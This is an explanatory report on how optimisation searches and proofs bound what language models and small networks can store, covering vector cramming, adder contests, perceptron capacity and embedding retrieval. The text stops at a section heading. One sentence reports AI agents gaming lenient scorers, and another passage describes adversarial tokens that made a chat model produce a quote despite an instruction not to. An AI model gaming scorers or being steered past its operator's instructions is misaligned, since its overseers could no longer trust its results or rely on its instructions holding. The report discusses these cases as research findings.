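# What small optimisation experiments can show about a model's capacity and abilities

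## What a limited search can and cannot show

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, searched for a vector (a list of numbers) that would make the small language model SmolLM2-1.7B reproduce a passage from a book. One search fitted an average of 335 tokens (words or pieces of words) into the vector. Another search, with the same model and test of success, fitted 957.

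Many claims about what a neural network can store, represent or do rest on small searches like these. A researcher optimises a vector or a small module attached to the network, or does a short training run, and reports the best result. Such experiments provide evidence about how much text a model has memorised, how much information its parameters can hold, what its internal activity encodes, and whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. They take little compute, and a success can be very convincing because anyone can check the solution. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or the search may have missed a solution that exists, and the result looks the same either way. Someone who saw only the lower of the two numbers above could easily have mistaken 335 tokens for a property of SmolLM2-1.7B.

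### The parts of a search

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities. SmolLM2-1.7B has about 1.7 billion of them. In many small experiments, the researchers freeze the model, which means they hold all its parameters fixed, and adjust only something they have attached to it, such as one extra vector placed in front of the text.

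The search tries to reduce the loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the experimenter wants. For text, the usual loss is cross-entropy. It is the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and it is measured in bits. A correct token adds 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, 3 bits if the probability was one eighth, and 0 bits if the model was certain of it. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the one-vector method that Tarasov and colleagues built on, and it measures a vector's contribution by how many bits the vector removes from this total.

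To lower the loss, the computer works out the gradient, which gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. It then takes a gradient step:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate sets the length of each step. If it is too small, the search is slow, and if it is too large, the search overshoots good solutions. The optimiser is the full rule for turning gradients into steps. The popular optimisers Adam and AdamW also keep running averages of past gradients. A hyperparameter is anything the experimenter chooses before the run, such as the learning rate or the optimiser. Searches usually start from random numbers, so two runs with identical hyperparameters can end in different places. Careful experimenters therefore use random restarts, repeating the search from new starting points, each fixed by a number called the seed. The optimisation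 budget is the number of steps, restarts, hyperparameter trials and examples the search was allowed to use. Tarasov and colleagues allowed at most 10,000 steps per text and at most 1,000 for each token they added to the target.

Finally, the experimenter has to decide what counts as reproducing the text. Under teacher forcing, the experimenter supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position and checks only whether the model ranks the right next token first. Under greedy decoding, the model adds its own most probable token to the sequence and predicts the next one from there. An early mistake counts as one wrong token under teacher forcing, but under greedy decoding it can make all the later tokens wrong too. With Llama-3.1-8B, Tarasov and colleagues obtained vectors that scored 99.1% under teacher forcing and 0.4% under greedy decoding, because the model got the first two tokens wrong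 in every text they tried.

### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

Let S be the set of all possible solutions. In the vector experiment, S contains every vector of the right length. Give each solution s a score f(s), say the number of tokens it reproduces. The capacity C* is the best score in the whole set:

C* = maximum of f(s) over all s in S.

A search with budget B tries some of these solutions, s₁ to sₙ, and keeps the best:

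C(B) = largest of f(s₁), …, f(sₙ).

Every solution that the search tried belongs to S, so the best of them cannot beat the best in S:

C(B) ≤ C*.

The proof holds for any model, optimiser or loss, provided the experimenter measured f correctly.

A successful search therefore gives a lower bound on capacity. The bound holds for each text, so it also holds for averages, and the vector capacity of SmolLM2-1.7B on those passages averages at least 957 tokens. These feasibility results show that at least one solution exists. A construction, meaning a solution that someone writes by hand or derives in a proof, also shows this, without any search.

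Now suppose that a search for 1,000 tokens stops at 957. This shows only that C(B) is below 1,000, and the capacity could still be 957 or 5,000. Establishing an upper bound, a value that the capacity cannot exceed, requires an argument that covers all of S, including the vectors that nobody tried. Published wording is often imprecise about this. Kuratov and colleagues write that vectors with compression ratios of up to 1,500 "exist", which their search does show. But in the same paper they also write of establishing "upper bounds on compression rates", which a search cannot do.

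If a search with a larger budget B′ includes everything tried with budget B, then C(B) ≤ C(B′) ≤ C*. The best result therefore never falls as the budget grows, but we can't tell from the results alone whether it has reached the maximum, C*.

A failed search does not logically rule out a solution, but it can still be evidence that none exists. The strength of that evidence depends on r, the probability that the search would succeed if a solution existed. Starting from even odds that a solution exists, the probability that it exists after one failure is (1 − r)/(2 − r). With r = 0.9 this is 9%, so the failure is strong evidence. With r = 0.1 it is 47%, so the failure is very weak evidence, and even ten independent failures would leave a probability of 26%.

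Rates as low as 0.1 do occur. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) trained very small transformers, the network design behind current language models, to add ten-digit numbers. With the earlier training recipe, about one seed in ten succeeded on a network of 75 parameters. A later recipe changed how often the training examples contained long chains of carried digits and how those examples were phased out, and three seeds out of three succeeded with 74 parameters. Three seeds are few, but a person who had tried the earlier recipe once would most likely have recorded a failure for a network that can learn to add. In practice, nobody knows r when they don't yet know whether a solution exists. They can only estimate it on positive controls, which are test cases with a known solution, and hope that the new case is no harder.

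### When the target is a minimum

Some questions are about the smallest thing that works, such as the smallest network that memorises a dataset or the shortest prompt that yields a given text. Write N* for the true minimum and N(B) for the smallest working solution that a search with budget B found. By the same reasoning, N(B) ≥ N*, so a successful search gives an upper bound on N*, but establishing a lower bound requires a proof.

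A public contest shows how far such an upper bound can fall. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a leaderboard for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. The contest grew out of a trial in which two AI coding agents received the same prompt. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Entrants have since trained models with as few as 62 parameters, and Zarechnev reached 57. Other entrants skipped training and set the weights by hand. The leaderboard lists a hand-coded model with 10 parameters, well below the range of 36 to 40 that Zarechnev, citing other hand-coded models, called the "representational floor". In October 2026, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-coded model with 5 parameters, built by a system of AI agents, that passed all 10,010 tests.

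Zarechnev had also computed a "discoverability gap", the factor by which training needs more parameters because the solution isn't known in advance, as 57 divided by 40, or 1.43. With 5 parameters in place of 40, the ratio is 11.4. The true gap could be larger or smaller than either figure, because the numerator and denominator are both upper bounds and either may still fall.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose counting a training text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly under greedy decoding. Their measure is the length of the text divided by the length of the shortest such prompt. Finding the shortest prompt exactly is infeasible, so they search for a short one. They start with five random tokens and optimise them for up to 200 steps. After a success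 they try again with one token fewer, and after a failure they add five tokens and allow 20% more steps. The prompt they find is at least as long as the shortest one, so the computed ratio is at most the true ratio. The search can therefore miss a memorised text by ending too soon, but it cannot wrongly count a text as memorised. The missed texts matter a good deal because the test is proposed as a tool for copyright disputes.

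### Where the gap comes from

Experimenters often search a smaller set than S, and they often score solutions by a somewhat different test from the one that their question calls for. Let P be the best score within the smaller set by the right test, Q the best score within that set by the test they used, and R the result they report. Then

C* − R = (C* − P) + (P − Q) + (Q − R).

The term C* − P is the loss from too narrow a search space. Q − R is the optimisation shortfall, which arises when the search space contains something better than the search found. Neither can be negative. The middle term, P − Q, is the effect of the criterion, and it is positive if the test is too strict and negative if it is too lax. Too lax a test can also push R above C*, and then the reported number is not a lower bound.

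The case at the start of this section is almost entirely one of optimisation shortfall. The plain search adjusted the vector e directly. The more successful one wrote it as e = Wz + b, where z is a list of 256 numbers, W a matrix and b a vector as long as e, and adjusted all three together, starting afresh for each text. Since b alone can be any vector, so can e. Tarasov and colleagues describe this search as restricting e to a low-dimensional subspace, which would be true if W and b were fixed. The two searches therefore had the same possible solutions and faced the same test, so the plain search fell short by at least 622 tokens on average. Whether the other search also fell short is unknown. The plain search's result also depended heavily on the learning rate, rising from 335 tokens at a rate of 0.1 to 455 at 0.5 and 500 at 1.0.

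The same paper includes an example of a search space that was too narrow. The team fitted one W and one b to 50 texts jointly, froze them, and then adjusted only z for 50 new texts. The average fell to 8.7 tokens. Vectors that hold hundreds of tokens presumably exist for the new texts too, but the fixed W and b put most of them out of reach. Part of the drop could still come from the optimiser failing to find the best z, since nobody has shown that the narrow space contains nothing better.

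A criterion of 99% under teacher forcing is too lax for testing whether the model can write the text out, as the 0.4% under greedy decoding shows. It is just as easy to make the criterion too strict. A common test for memorisation gives the model the opening of a text and requires an exact continuation, but Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this misses a text whose exact continuation was the model's second choice. A lax test is more dangerous with a stronger search, which is more likely to find solutions that pass the test without serving its purpose. Ganesan reports that the AI agents in the *Infinity Machine* project gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round.

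### What exists, what a procedure reaches, what happens in ordinary use

The sentence "the model can store 335 tokens in a vector" can mean at least three things. It may mean that a vector holding those tokens exists, which is a claim about the capacity C*. It may mean that a stated training procedure can find such a vector within a stated budget, which is a claim about what this report calls trainable capacity. Or it may mean that the model stores that many tokens in a vector in ordinary use, without any search.

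AdderBoard lists hand-coded and trained transformers separately. Hand-coded entries show that a transformer of a given size can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights, while trained entries show that the solution can be learned. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines capacity as a property of a learning algorithm, so its estimate of about 3.6 bits of stored information per trainable parameter applies to weights that training reaches, and other weights might hold more.

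A low result is a valid measurement of the search procedure that produced it. The plain search, for example, reaches 335 tokens at a learning rate of 0.1 within 10,000 steps. Readers may mistake this number for C* if a report gives it without these conditions.

Ordinary use can differ from both, in either direction. Tarasov and colleagues tested SmolLM2-1.7B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. When they put a vector that perfectly encoded each passage in front of it, accuracy fell from 53.6% to 37.0%, although the passage itself was still in the input. A vector that makes a model recite a text need not help it use the text, and may get in the way. Conversely, Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed the chat model Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotes, and it refused a request for one. Their search then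 found a few odd tokens that, when added to the request, made the model produce the quote word for word despite the instruction, so a test of ordinary behaviour would have missed that the model had stored the quote.

### A run that levels off and then jumps

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter optimises one vector to make a frozen model reproduce a 100-token text, and records the following.

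| Steps | Loss (bits, whole text) | Correct tokens out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 35 |
| 500 | 210 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 152 | 66 |
| 2,000 | 150 | 66 |
| 4,000 | 149 | 67 |
| 6,000 | 148 | 67 |
| 6,500 | 40 | 91 |
| 8,000 | 3 | 100 |

Suppose the rule is to stop once the loss improves by less than 2% over 1,000 steps. The loss improves by 1.3% between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the run ends at step 2,000 with 66 correct tokens. This shows that one vector can bring the text to at least 66 correct tokens, but it would be false to conclude that one vector can hold only about 66 tokens of it. Tripling the budget to 6,000 steps would have found just one more correct token, which would have made a cautious researcher more confident in the false conclusion.

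Stopping this run at step 500 would have been less misleading than stopping it at step 4,000. The loss was still dropping fast at step 500, so anyone looking at the curve would have recognised the run as budget-limited, meaning that it reached its cap while the result was still improving. A run has converged when further optimisation would no longer change the result appreciably, so a claim of convergence is a claim about steps that nobody has taken. At step 4,000 this run would pass most practical tests of convergence, although it has not converged.

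By step 8,000 the vector reproduces all 100 tokens of the text, which gives a lower bound of 100. No vector can get more than 100 tokens right in a text of this length, so C* = 100 exactly. The maximum for a longer text would still be unknown.

Suppose the experimenter repeats the search from five random starts, running 8,000 steps each time, and gets scores of 100, 67, 67, 100 and 66. The best result shows that a solution scoring 100 exists. The success rate shows how often the search found one in these runs, which was two times in five. The average score of 80 is less informative because each run scored either 100 or about 67.

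In real training, the loss can stay almost flat and then drop suddenly. This happened when Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to output the sums of neighbouring numbers in a list. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, but the network was already shifting its attention (the weights that decide which earlier positions feed into a prediction) towards the two numbers it needed to add. Gopalani and Hu could see this only because they knew what the finished solution looked like, which a researcher asking whether any solution exists does not know.

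In delayed generalisation, or "grokking", a related phenomenon, the loss on the training examples is an even poorer guide to later improvement. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. It fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on examples it had not seen, with very little sign of progress before step 100,000. They usually stopped training at that point, but for this run they allowed ten times as many steps and switched off weight decay, a setting that speeds up generalisation, to show how late the change can come. For another operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they report that the network never generalised within the allowed number of steps, even with 95% of all the examples to train on. They call those models converged, but a run stopped at 100,000 steps cannot show whether the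 network would have generalised later.

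## Proofs: what it takes to show that something cannot be stored

An upper bound on what a model can store needs a proof that covers every possible solution. Several such proofs exist, some only a few lines long, but they often rule out less than they first appear to.

### Counting

Suppose that a vector consists of d numbers and that the computer stores each number in b bits. There are then at most 2^(db) different vectors. Under greedy decoding, a frozen model always continues from the same vector in the same way, so each vector produces only one text of any given length. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L texts of L tokens. If every one of those texts is to have a vector that produces it, V^L can be no larger than 2^(db), so

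L ≤ db / log₂ V.

Kuratov and colleagues work this out for vectors of 2,048 numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the formula gives 65,536 / 16.97, or about 3,860 tokens. Their best search on this model reached 1,568. The bound does not depend on the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps or the model's weights, because no decoder can turn 2^65,536 vectors into more than 2^65,536 texts of the same length.

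The bound applies to storing arbitrary texts. At every length above 3,862 tokens, at least one text has no vector that produces it, but the bound does not identify that text or show that any particular text of 4,000 tokens cannot be stored. A model may well write out one word 10,000 times with hardly any information from the vector. Kuratov and colleagues overstate the result when they present the formula as the maximum number of tokens that a model can generate from one vector. The passages that Tarasov and colleagues tried to store were also particular texts, so counting sets no upper bound on how much of any one of them a vector can store.

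However, long texts that have a vector are rare. At most 2^(db) of the V^L texts of length L can have one, and at 3,900 tokens this is less than one text in 2^641. A text of 3,900 tokens chosen uniformly at random therefore almost certainly has no vector. Ordinary prose is much more predictable, so there are far fewer than V^L plausible passages of length L, and the counting argument would allow a vector to store longer passages of prose.

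The same argument applies to a network's parameters. A network with P parameters of b bits each can learn every assignment of M possible answers to N questions only if Pb ≥ N log₂ M. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, extended this to learners that make mistakes. Their learner sees all the answers, stores B bits, and must later answer from those bits alone. B bits have room for about B / log₂ M answers. They proved that the learner's expected loss is at least log₂ M times the share of questions outside the B / log₂ M most common ones. The proof holds however the learner chooses the bits or reads them back.

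### Why √N parameters and N parameters can both be right

A counting argument limits how many bits a model can store, but theorems about memorisation are often stated in terms of parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorise a label for each of N input sequences with a number of parameters that grows only as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues proved that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so N facts take about N parameters. For a million facts, the two results seem to differ by a factor of a thousand.

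Kajitsuka and Sato assume that the token vectors in the input are neither too long nor too close together. Without some such separation, memorising N arbitrary points takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters, as Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997. Kajitsuka and Sato's transformer is 14 units wide and about √N layers deep, and it needs only one attention layer, which simply averages over the sequence. The most important condition here is precision, because each parameter needs about √N bits. A million sequences with yes-or-no labels would take roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each, or about a million bits in total, which matches the minimum found by counting the possible labellings.

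They also proved that about √N parameters are necessary, however precise those parameters are. Unlimited precision allows infinitely many parameter settings, so the proof bounds the number of different labellings the network can produce instead of counting settings. It uses sequences that repeat a single token. Attention cannot distinguish between identical tokens, so on these sequences the transformer behaves like a plain feed-forward network. A feed-forward network with W parameters can fit every possible labelling of at most about W² inputs. This limit applies only to fitting every labelling, since a tiny network can fit a million labels if they are all the same.

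Nichani and colleagues give each question x a random vector e_x and each answer y a random vector u_y. All these vectors have length 1 and d coordinates, and they stay fixed. The facts go into a d × d matrix W, which the paper simply writes down:

W = sum over all questions x of u_f(x) e_xᵀ,

where f(x) is the right answer to x. To answer a question, the network computes W e_x and picks the answer whose vector matches the result best. The right answer scores about 1. Each of the other stored facts typically adds noise of about 1/d to the score of a wrong answer, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Over N facts the noise adds up to about √N / d. The scheme therefore works as long as N is somewhat smaller than d², which is the number of entries in W. It also assumes that no two questions share an answer. If many do, their contributions to that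 answer's score pile up, and the capacity of the matrix can drop to about d.

W also works with low-precision entries, so both theorems need about N bits in total, up to logarithmic factors. Kajitsuka and Sato put those bits into far fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues do, so each parameter has to hold very many bits. Real networks store their parameters in 16 or 32 bits at most, so the linear result is the better guide to them. It is also closer to what training does. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single gradient step on a suitable loss produces their matrix, whereas training cannot find the √N constructions at low precision.

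The fixed vectors matter too, because a network that can adjust them can store facts there. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts and looked for the narrowest one that could learn them all. For 49,920 facts, each with 16,640 possible answers, that transformer had only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which holds one trainable vector for each token. Those parameters cannot hold all the facts, which amount to about 700,000 bits, because they have room for less than 148,000 bits even at 32 bits each. We can therefore conclude, without examining the trained weights, that at least 550,000 bits are in the embedding table, which contained 99% of all the parameters.

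### The perceptron: where solutions exist and where searches find them

The perceptron is one of the simplest trainable networks. It multiplies N inputs by N weights, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise. Storing M patterns means finding weights that give the required answer on every pattern. Mathematicians know a good deal about when such weights exist and when an algorithm can find them, so the perceptron is a rare case where the two can be compared.

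In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2^M possible sets of answers a perceptron with real-valued weights can give. If any N of the patterns are linearly independent, the number is

2 × [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, N−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With two weights and four patterns, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible sets. Whenever M = 2N, the perceptron can give exactly half of them. For large N, it can give nearly all of them if M is clearly below 2N and almost none if M is clearly above, so its capacity is two random patterns per weight. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner used methods from statistical physics to calculate how the capacity falls when the perceptron must also get each answer right by a set margin.

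Each pattern puts one linear inequality on the weights. If the weights are real-valued, linear programming, a standard method for such problems, finds a solution efficiently whenever one exists.

For a binary perceptron, whose N weights can only be +1 or −1, simple counting gives an upper bound on how many random patterns can be stored. There are 2^N settings of the weights, and each gets a random pattern right with probability one half, so the expected number of settings that get all M patterns right is 2^(N−M). This number tends to zero as N grows if the density, M/N, is above 1, so the limit is at most 1. The true limit is lower. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used a non-rigorous calculation to predict a limit of about 0.833. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) proved that solutions exist below this density, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising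 perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved that none exist above it. Each proof relied on an unproved numerical condition. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) proved both conditions with computer calculations that track every rounding error, and placed the limit between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

Efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some power of N, fall well short of this. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024) lets the weights take any value between −1 and 1, solves one linear program, and rounds the result. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (Zhang and Li, 2026) repeats the linear program several times and freezes each weight once it reaches +1 or −1. *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) studies online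 algorithms, which receive the data for one weight at a time and must permanently fix that weight before receiving the next.

| Density (patterns per weight) | What happens for large N | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.833 | No solution exists | Proof |
| Below 0.833 | Solutions exist | Proof |
| Up to about 0.74 | Message-passing heuristics find solutions | Experiments |
| 0.60 | Repeated linear programs find solutions | Numerical evaluation of a proved formula (Zhang and Li) |
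| Above 0.367 | No online algorithm succeeds reliably | Proof (Jo and Lee) |
| Below 0.327 | An online algorithm finds solutions | Proof (Jo and Lee) |
| Up to 0.1 | One linear program with rounding finds solutions | Proof (Li, Schramm and Zhou) |

At a density of 0.8, a large binary perceptron almost certainly has solutions, but no known efficient algorithm finds them. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the patterns do not fit because every method in the table failed. In the terms of the previous section, the probability r that a search succeeds when a solution exists is close to zero here, so even many failures are almost no evidence that the patterns do not fit. The best proved guarantee also rose from 0.1 to 0.327 in 2026, while the capacity stayed the same.

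The result that no online algorithm succeeds above 0.367 is also an upper bound, but on trainable capacity. It covers every online algorithm, however much computing time the algorithm uses, but not other procedures. Repeated linear programs are not online, and they appear to get past 0.367 easily. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) develops a theory of the best that gradient descent and similar algorithms can achieve on perceptron problems, where "similar" means that the output changes only gradually when the data change. Nobody has yet computed the resulting limit for the binary perceptron without a margin.

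Part of the difficulty is that, at every density, all but a vanishing share of solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching any other solution requires flipping a constant fraction of the weights. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) proves that an online algorithm has a vanishing chance of ending at an isolated solution. Once the algorithm has fixed most of the weights, at most one isolated solution is still compatible with them, and the algorithm would have to guess every remaining weight correctly. When online algorithms succeed, they must be finding rare solutions that have others nearby. This does not fully explain where algorithms stop succeeding, though. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik and colleagues, 2022) points out that, in a symmetric variant of the problem, rare clusters of solutions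 exist at every density below the limit, including densities where all known efficient algorithms fail.

### Writing the weights by hand

Constructions such as the matrix of Nichani and colleagues give lower bounds on capacity without a search, so the bounds don't depend on how good an optimiser is. A poor construction can still fall short of the true capacity, as a poor search can.

A public challenge issued in 2026 asks entrants to write a neural network's weights by hand. The network takes two tokens and must return the label randomly assigned to that pair. It has one hidden layer of neurons, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Entrants may use any method except gradient descent and other general-purpose optimisers.

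A hidden layer with one more neuron than there are tokens is enough to store a label for every possible pair. In one solution, the labels are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each token has its own neuron.

1. The first token sends a large negative input to every token's neuron except its own, which switches the others off.
2. The second token sends each neuron i the label of the pair (i, second token). Only the first token's neuron is still on, so the hidden layer now outputs the correct label as a number, h.
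3. The extra neuron always outputs 1. The network uses it to give each label y the score yh − y²/2, which is highest when y = h.

Anyone can check this by hand, and it holds for any assignment of labels, whereas a training run would show only that the assignment used in that run fits.

With fewer neurons than tokens, the problem is much harder. When 90% of the answers have to be right, a trained network stores about 9.7 times as many pairs as the best construction of the same size published with the challenge. The construction does even worse when all the answers have to be right, and that gap widens as the networks grow. In the contest for small adding networks, however, setting the parameters by hand worked better, needing only 5 parameters compared with 57 for training. Neither method reliably gives the better bound, so it makes sense to try both and keep the stronger result.

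The training runs behind the challenge also include a case where a search provably fell short. Networks whose attention could adapt learned fewer pairs than networks whose attention was fixed to a plain average, in some comparisons by a wide margin. Adaptable attention computes a plain average when its key and query weights are zero, so its capacity is at least as high. The lower result must therefore come from the optimiser. When one search space contains another, a comparison like this can reveal a shortfall without anyone knowing the true maximum.

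### Guarantees about one trained model

Capacity proofs cover every setting of a model's weights, but one can also fix the weights of a single trained model and prove something about every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for 151 small transformers they had trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

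The model has only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the most direct proof is to run it on all of them. This gave an average accuracy of 99.92% and took about 2^47 arithmetic operations per model. A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. If the model is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs related to them. This proof took about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

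Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs further by using what they had learned about how the models work. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. The best of these proofs took about 2^21 operations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 70.2%, and some variants guaranteed practically nothing. The models' accuracy had not changed, so the entire drop from 99.92% is due to the weaker proofs.

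A guarantee of 95.3% means that the model errs on at most 4.7% of inputs, including untested ones. It does not limit what the same network could do with other weights. Showing that a trained model never produces a certain output requires a proof of this kind, but showing that no further training could make it produce that output requires a proof about all the weights that training could reach.

### Why the bounds are loose for large models

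A network can reach the counting bound only if every setting of its parameters does something different and useful. In practice many settings are equivalent. For example, swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. For a network with 16-bit parameters, the counting bound is 16 bits per parameter, whereas Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6. Some of that gap may be due to training and some to the looseness of the bound, but these figures don't show how much is due to each. For the binary perceptron, the counting bound is 1 bit per parameter and the exact capacity is 0.833. Nobody has a similarly exact calculation for a large transformer.

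Many of the theorems describe only how requirements grow. A bound on the order of √N parameters for memorising N sequences leaves out a constant factor, so it does not give a minimum for any particular network. Even with a constant of 1, the bound for the 49,920 facts in Basareh and colleagues' experiment would be 223 parameters, while their network used 4,617 besides its embedding table. The theorems also concern arbitrary labels, whereas real text has patterns that a model can exploit.

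Proving something about a single trained model by checking every input is infeasible at scale, since a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 2.7 × 10^20 inputs of just four tokens. Shorter proofs have to approximate parts of the network and allow for the error. Gross and colleagues found that small errors in separate matrices were harmless in the actual model because they mostly did not reinforce one another. Unless a proof shows why the errors don't reinforce one another, it has to allow for the worst possible combination. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. This network had only one layer, and large models have dozens. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead. These estimates might be much tighter, but they could be wrong for a particular model, so they would not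 be upper bounds.

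## Search retrieval by embeddings: a failed optimisation beside a known solution

Many search systems represent each document by an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes from the text. The network also turns each query into a vector, and the system scores a document by the inner product of the two vectors, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It returns the k documents with the highest scores, called the top-k set. Such systems are fast because they compute the document vectors in advance, but a single vector, usually of at most 4,096 numbers, then has to represent the whole document.

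In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether there are sets of documents that no query can retrieve. From a theorem and an optimisation experiment, they concluded that the dimension of the vectors limits which top-k sets a system can return. The theorem is correct, but the experiment used sets of two documents. In exact arithmetic, four dimensions are enough to return every such set, however many documents there are.

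### The theorem

Suppose a table marks each document as relevant (+1) or irrelevant (−1) to each query. The table's sign rank is the smallest dimension in which every query and document can have a vector such that the inner product is positive for relevant pairs and negative for irrelevant ones. Ranking relevant documents above irrelevant ones is slightly easier, because the cut-off between their scores may differ from query to query. Weller and colleagues proved that, for a table of sign rank r, the smallest dimension that allows this ranking is either r − 1 or r.

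Some tables have a very high sign rank, so for any fixed dimension there are relevance patterns that no embedding model of that dimension can reproduce. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) gives a concrete family of patterns, indexed by a number m, for which the required dimension grows exponentially with m.

The experiment tested another pattern, in which every pair of documents is the right answer to some query. Mathematicians had already settled its sign rank. In 1985 Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed that a table with at most k relevant documents per query has a sign rank of at most 2k + 1. In 2016 Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff showed that the table of all sets of k documents has a sign rank of exactly 2k + 1 once there are at least 3k + 1 documents. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives both proofs. For pairs (k = 2), the sign rank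 is therefore 5 and the required dimension is 4 or 5 for any collection of seven or more documents. In a revised version of their paper, Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the sign rank of this pattern depends only on k.

### The free-embedding experiment

To give embeddings their best chance, Weller and colleagues left out the neural network and the text. They gave each of n documents a vector and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs a query vector, all random and of unit length, and optimised these vectors directly on the correct answers. They call this "free embedding" optimisation. The optimiser was Adam and the loss was InfoNCE, which for each query and each of its relevant documents is

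−log [exp(score of this document) / sum of exp(score) over all documents],

usually with the scores multiplied by a constant first. Every step used all the queries, and after every step the team rescaled the vectors to unit length. A run ended when the loss had not improved for 1,000 steps. They increased the number of documents until the search could no longer rank the right pair on top for every query, and recorded that point as the "critical-n".

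They did this for every dimension d from 4 to 45. The critical number was 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 36 in 10, 120 in 20, 261 in 30 and 626 in 45. The cubic curve

n = −10.5322 + 4.0309d + 0.0520d² + 0.0037d³

fits these points very closely (r² = 0.999). Weller and colleagues extended it to the sizes of real embeddings, which gave 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, about 91 times the largest dimension they had tested.

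The paper argues that if free optimisation cannot solve the problem, "real retrieval models will not be able to either". A real model can only produce vectors that the free search could also have chosen, so its capacity is no higher than that of free vectors. However, the critical numbers show only what one search reached, and the paper claims a bound on the sign rank only from successful runs. The close fit of the curve doesn't show that the search reached the true limit, since a search can fall short in a regular way. A footnote in the introduction adds the qualification "At least with current optimization techniques for retrieval".

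### A solution in four dimensions

Give each document its own angle t on a circle, and let its vector be

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t).

For the pair of documents at angles a and b, use the query

(cos a + cos b, sin a + sin b, −cos(a+b)/2, −sin(a+b)/2).

The score of the document at angle t is then

cos(t−a) + cos(t−b) − ½ cos(2t−a−b).

The identity cos x cos y = ½[cos(x+y) + cos(x−y)] turns this into

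1 + ½ cos(a−b) − (1 − cos(t−a))(1 − cos(t−b)).

The first two terms are the same for every document. The product at the end is zero at t = a and t = b, and positive at every other angle. The two relevant documents therefore share the highest score, and every other document scores lower.

We can check this with four documents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For the pair at 0° and 180°, the query (0, 0, ½, 0) gives those two documents a score of ½ and the others −½. With only the first two coordinates, no query could pick out this pair, because a score on a plain circle has a single peak and falls on both sides of it. The coordinates with 2t allow the score to have two peaks.

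The construction works for any number of documents, because there are always more angles to use. All the document vectors have length √2, so they can be rescaled to unit length without changing any ranking, and so can the queries. The solution is therefore in the space that the free search explored. Three dimensions would not be enough for seven or more documents, because the sign rank is 5. For pairs, then, there is no limit on the number of documents once there are four dimensions, and the experiment started at four.

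Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a similar classical construction, the cyclic polytope, to show in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that 2k dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of up to k documents. In exact arithmetic, 4,096 dimensions can therefore represent any relevance pattern in which no query has more than 2,048 relevant documents.

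### Other searches on the same problem

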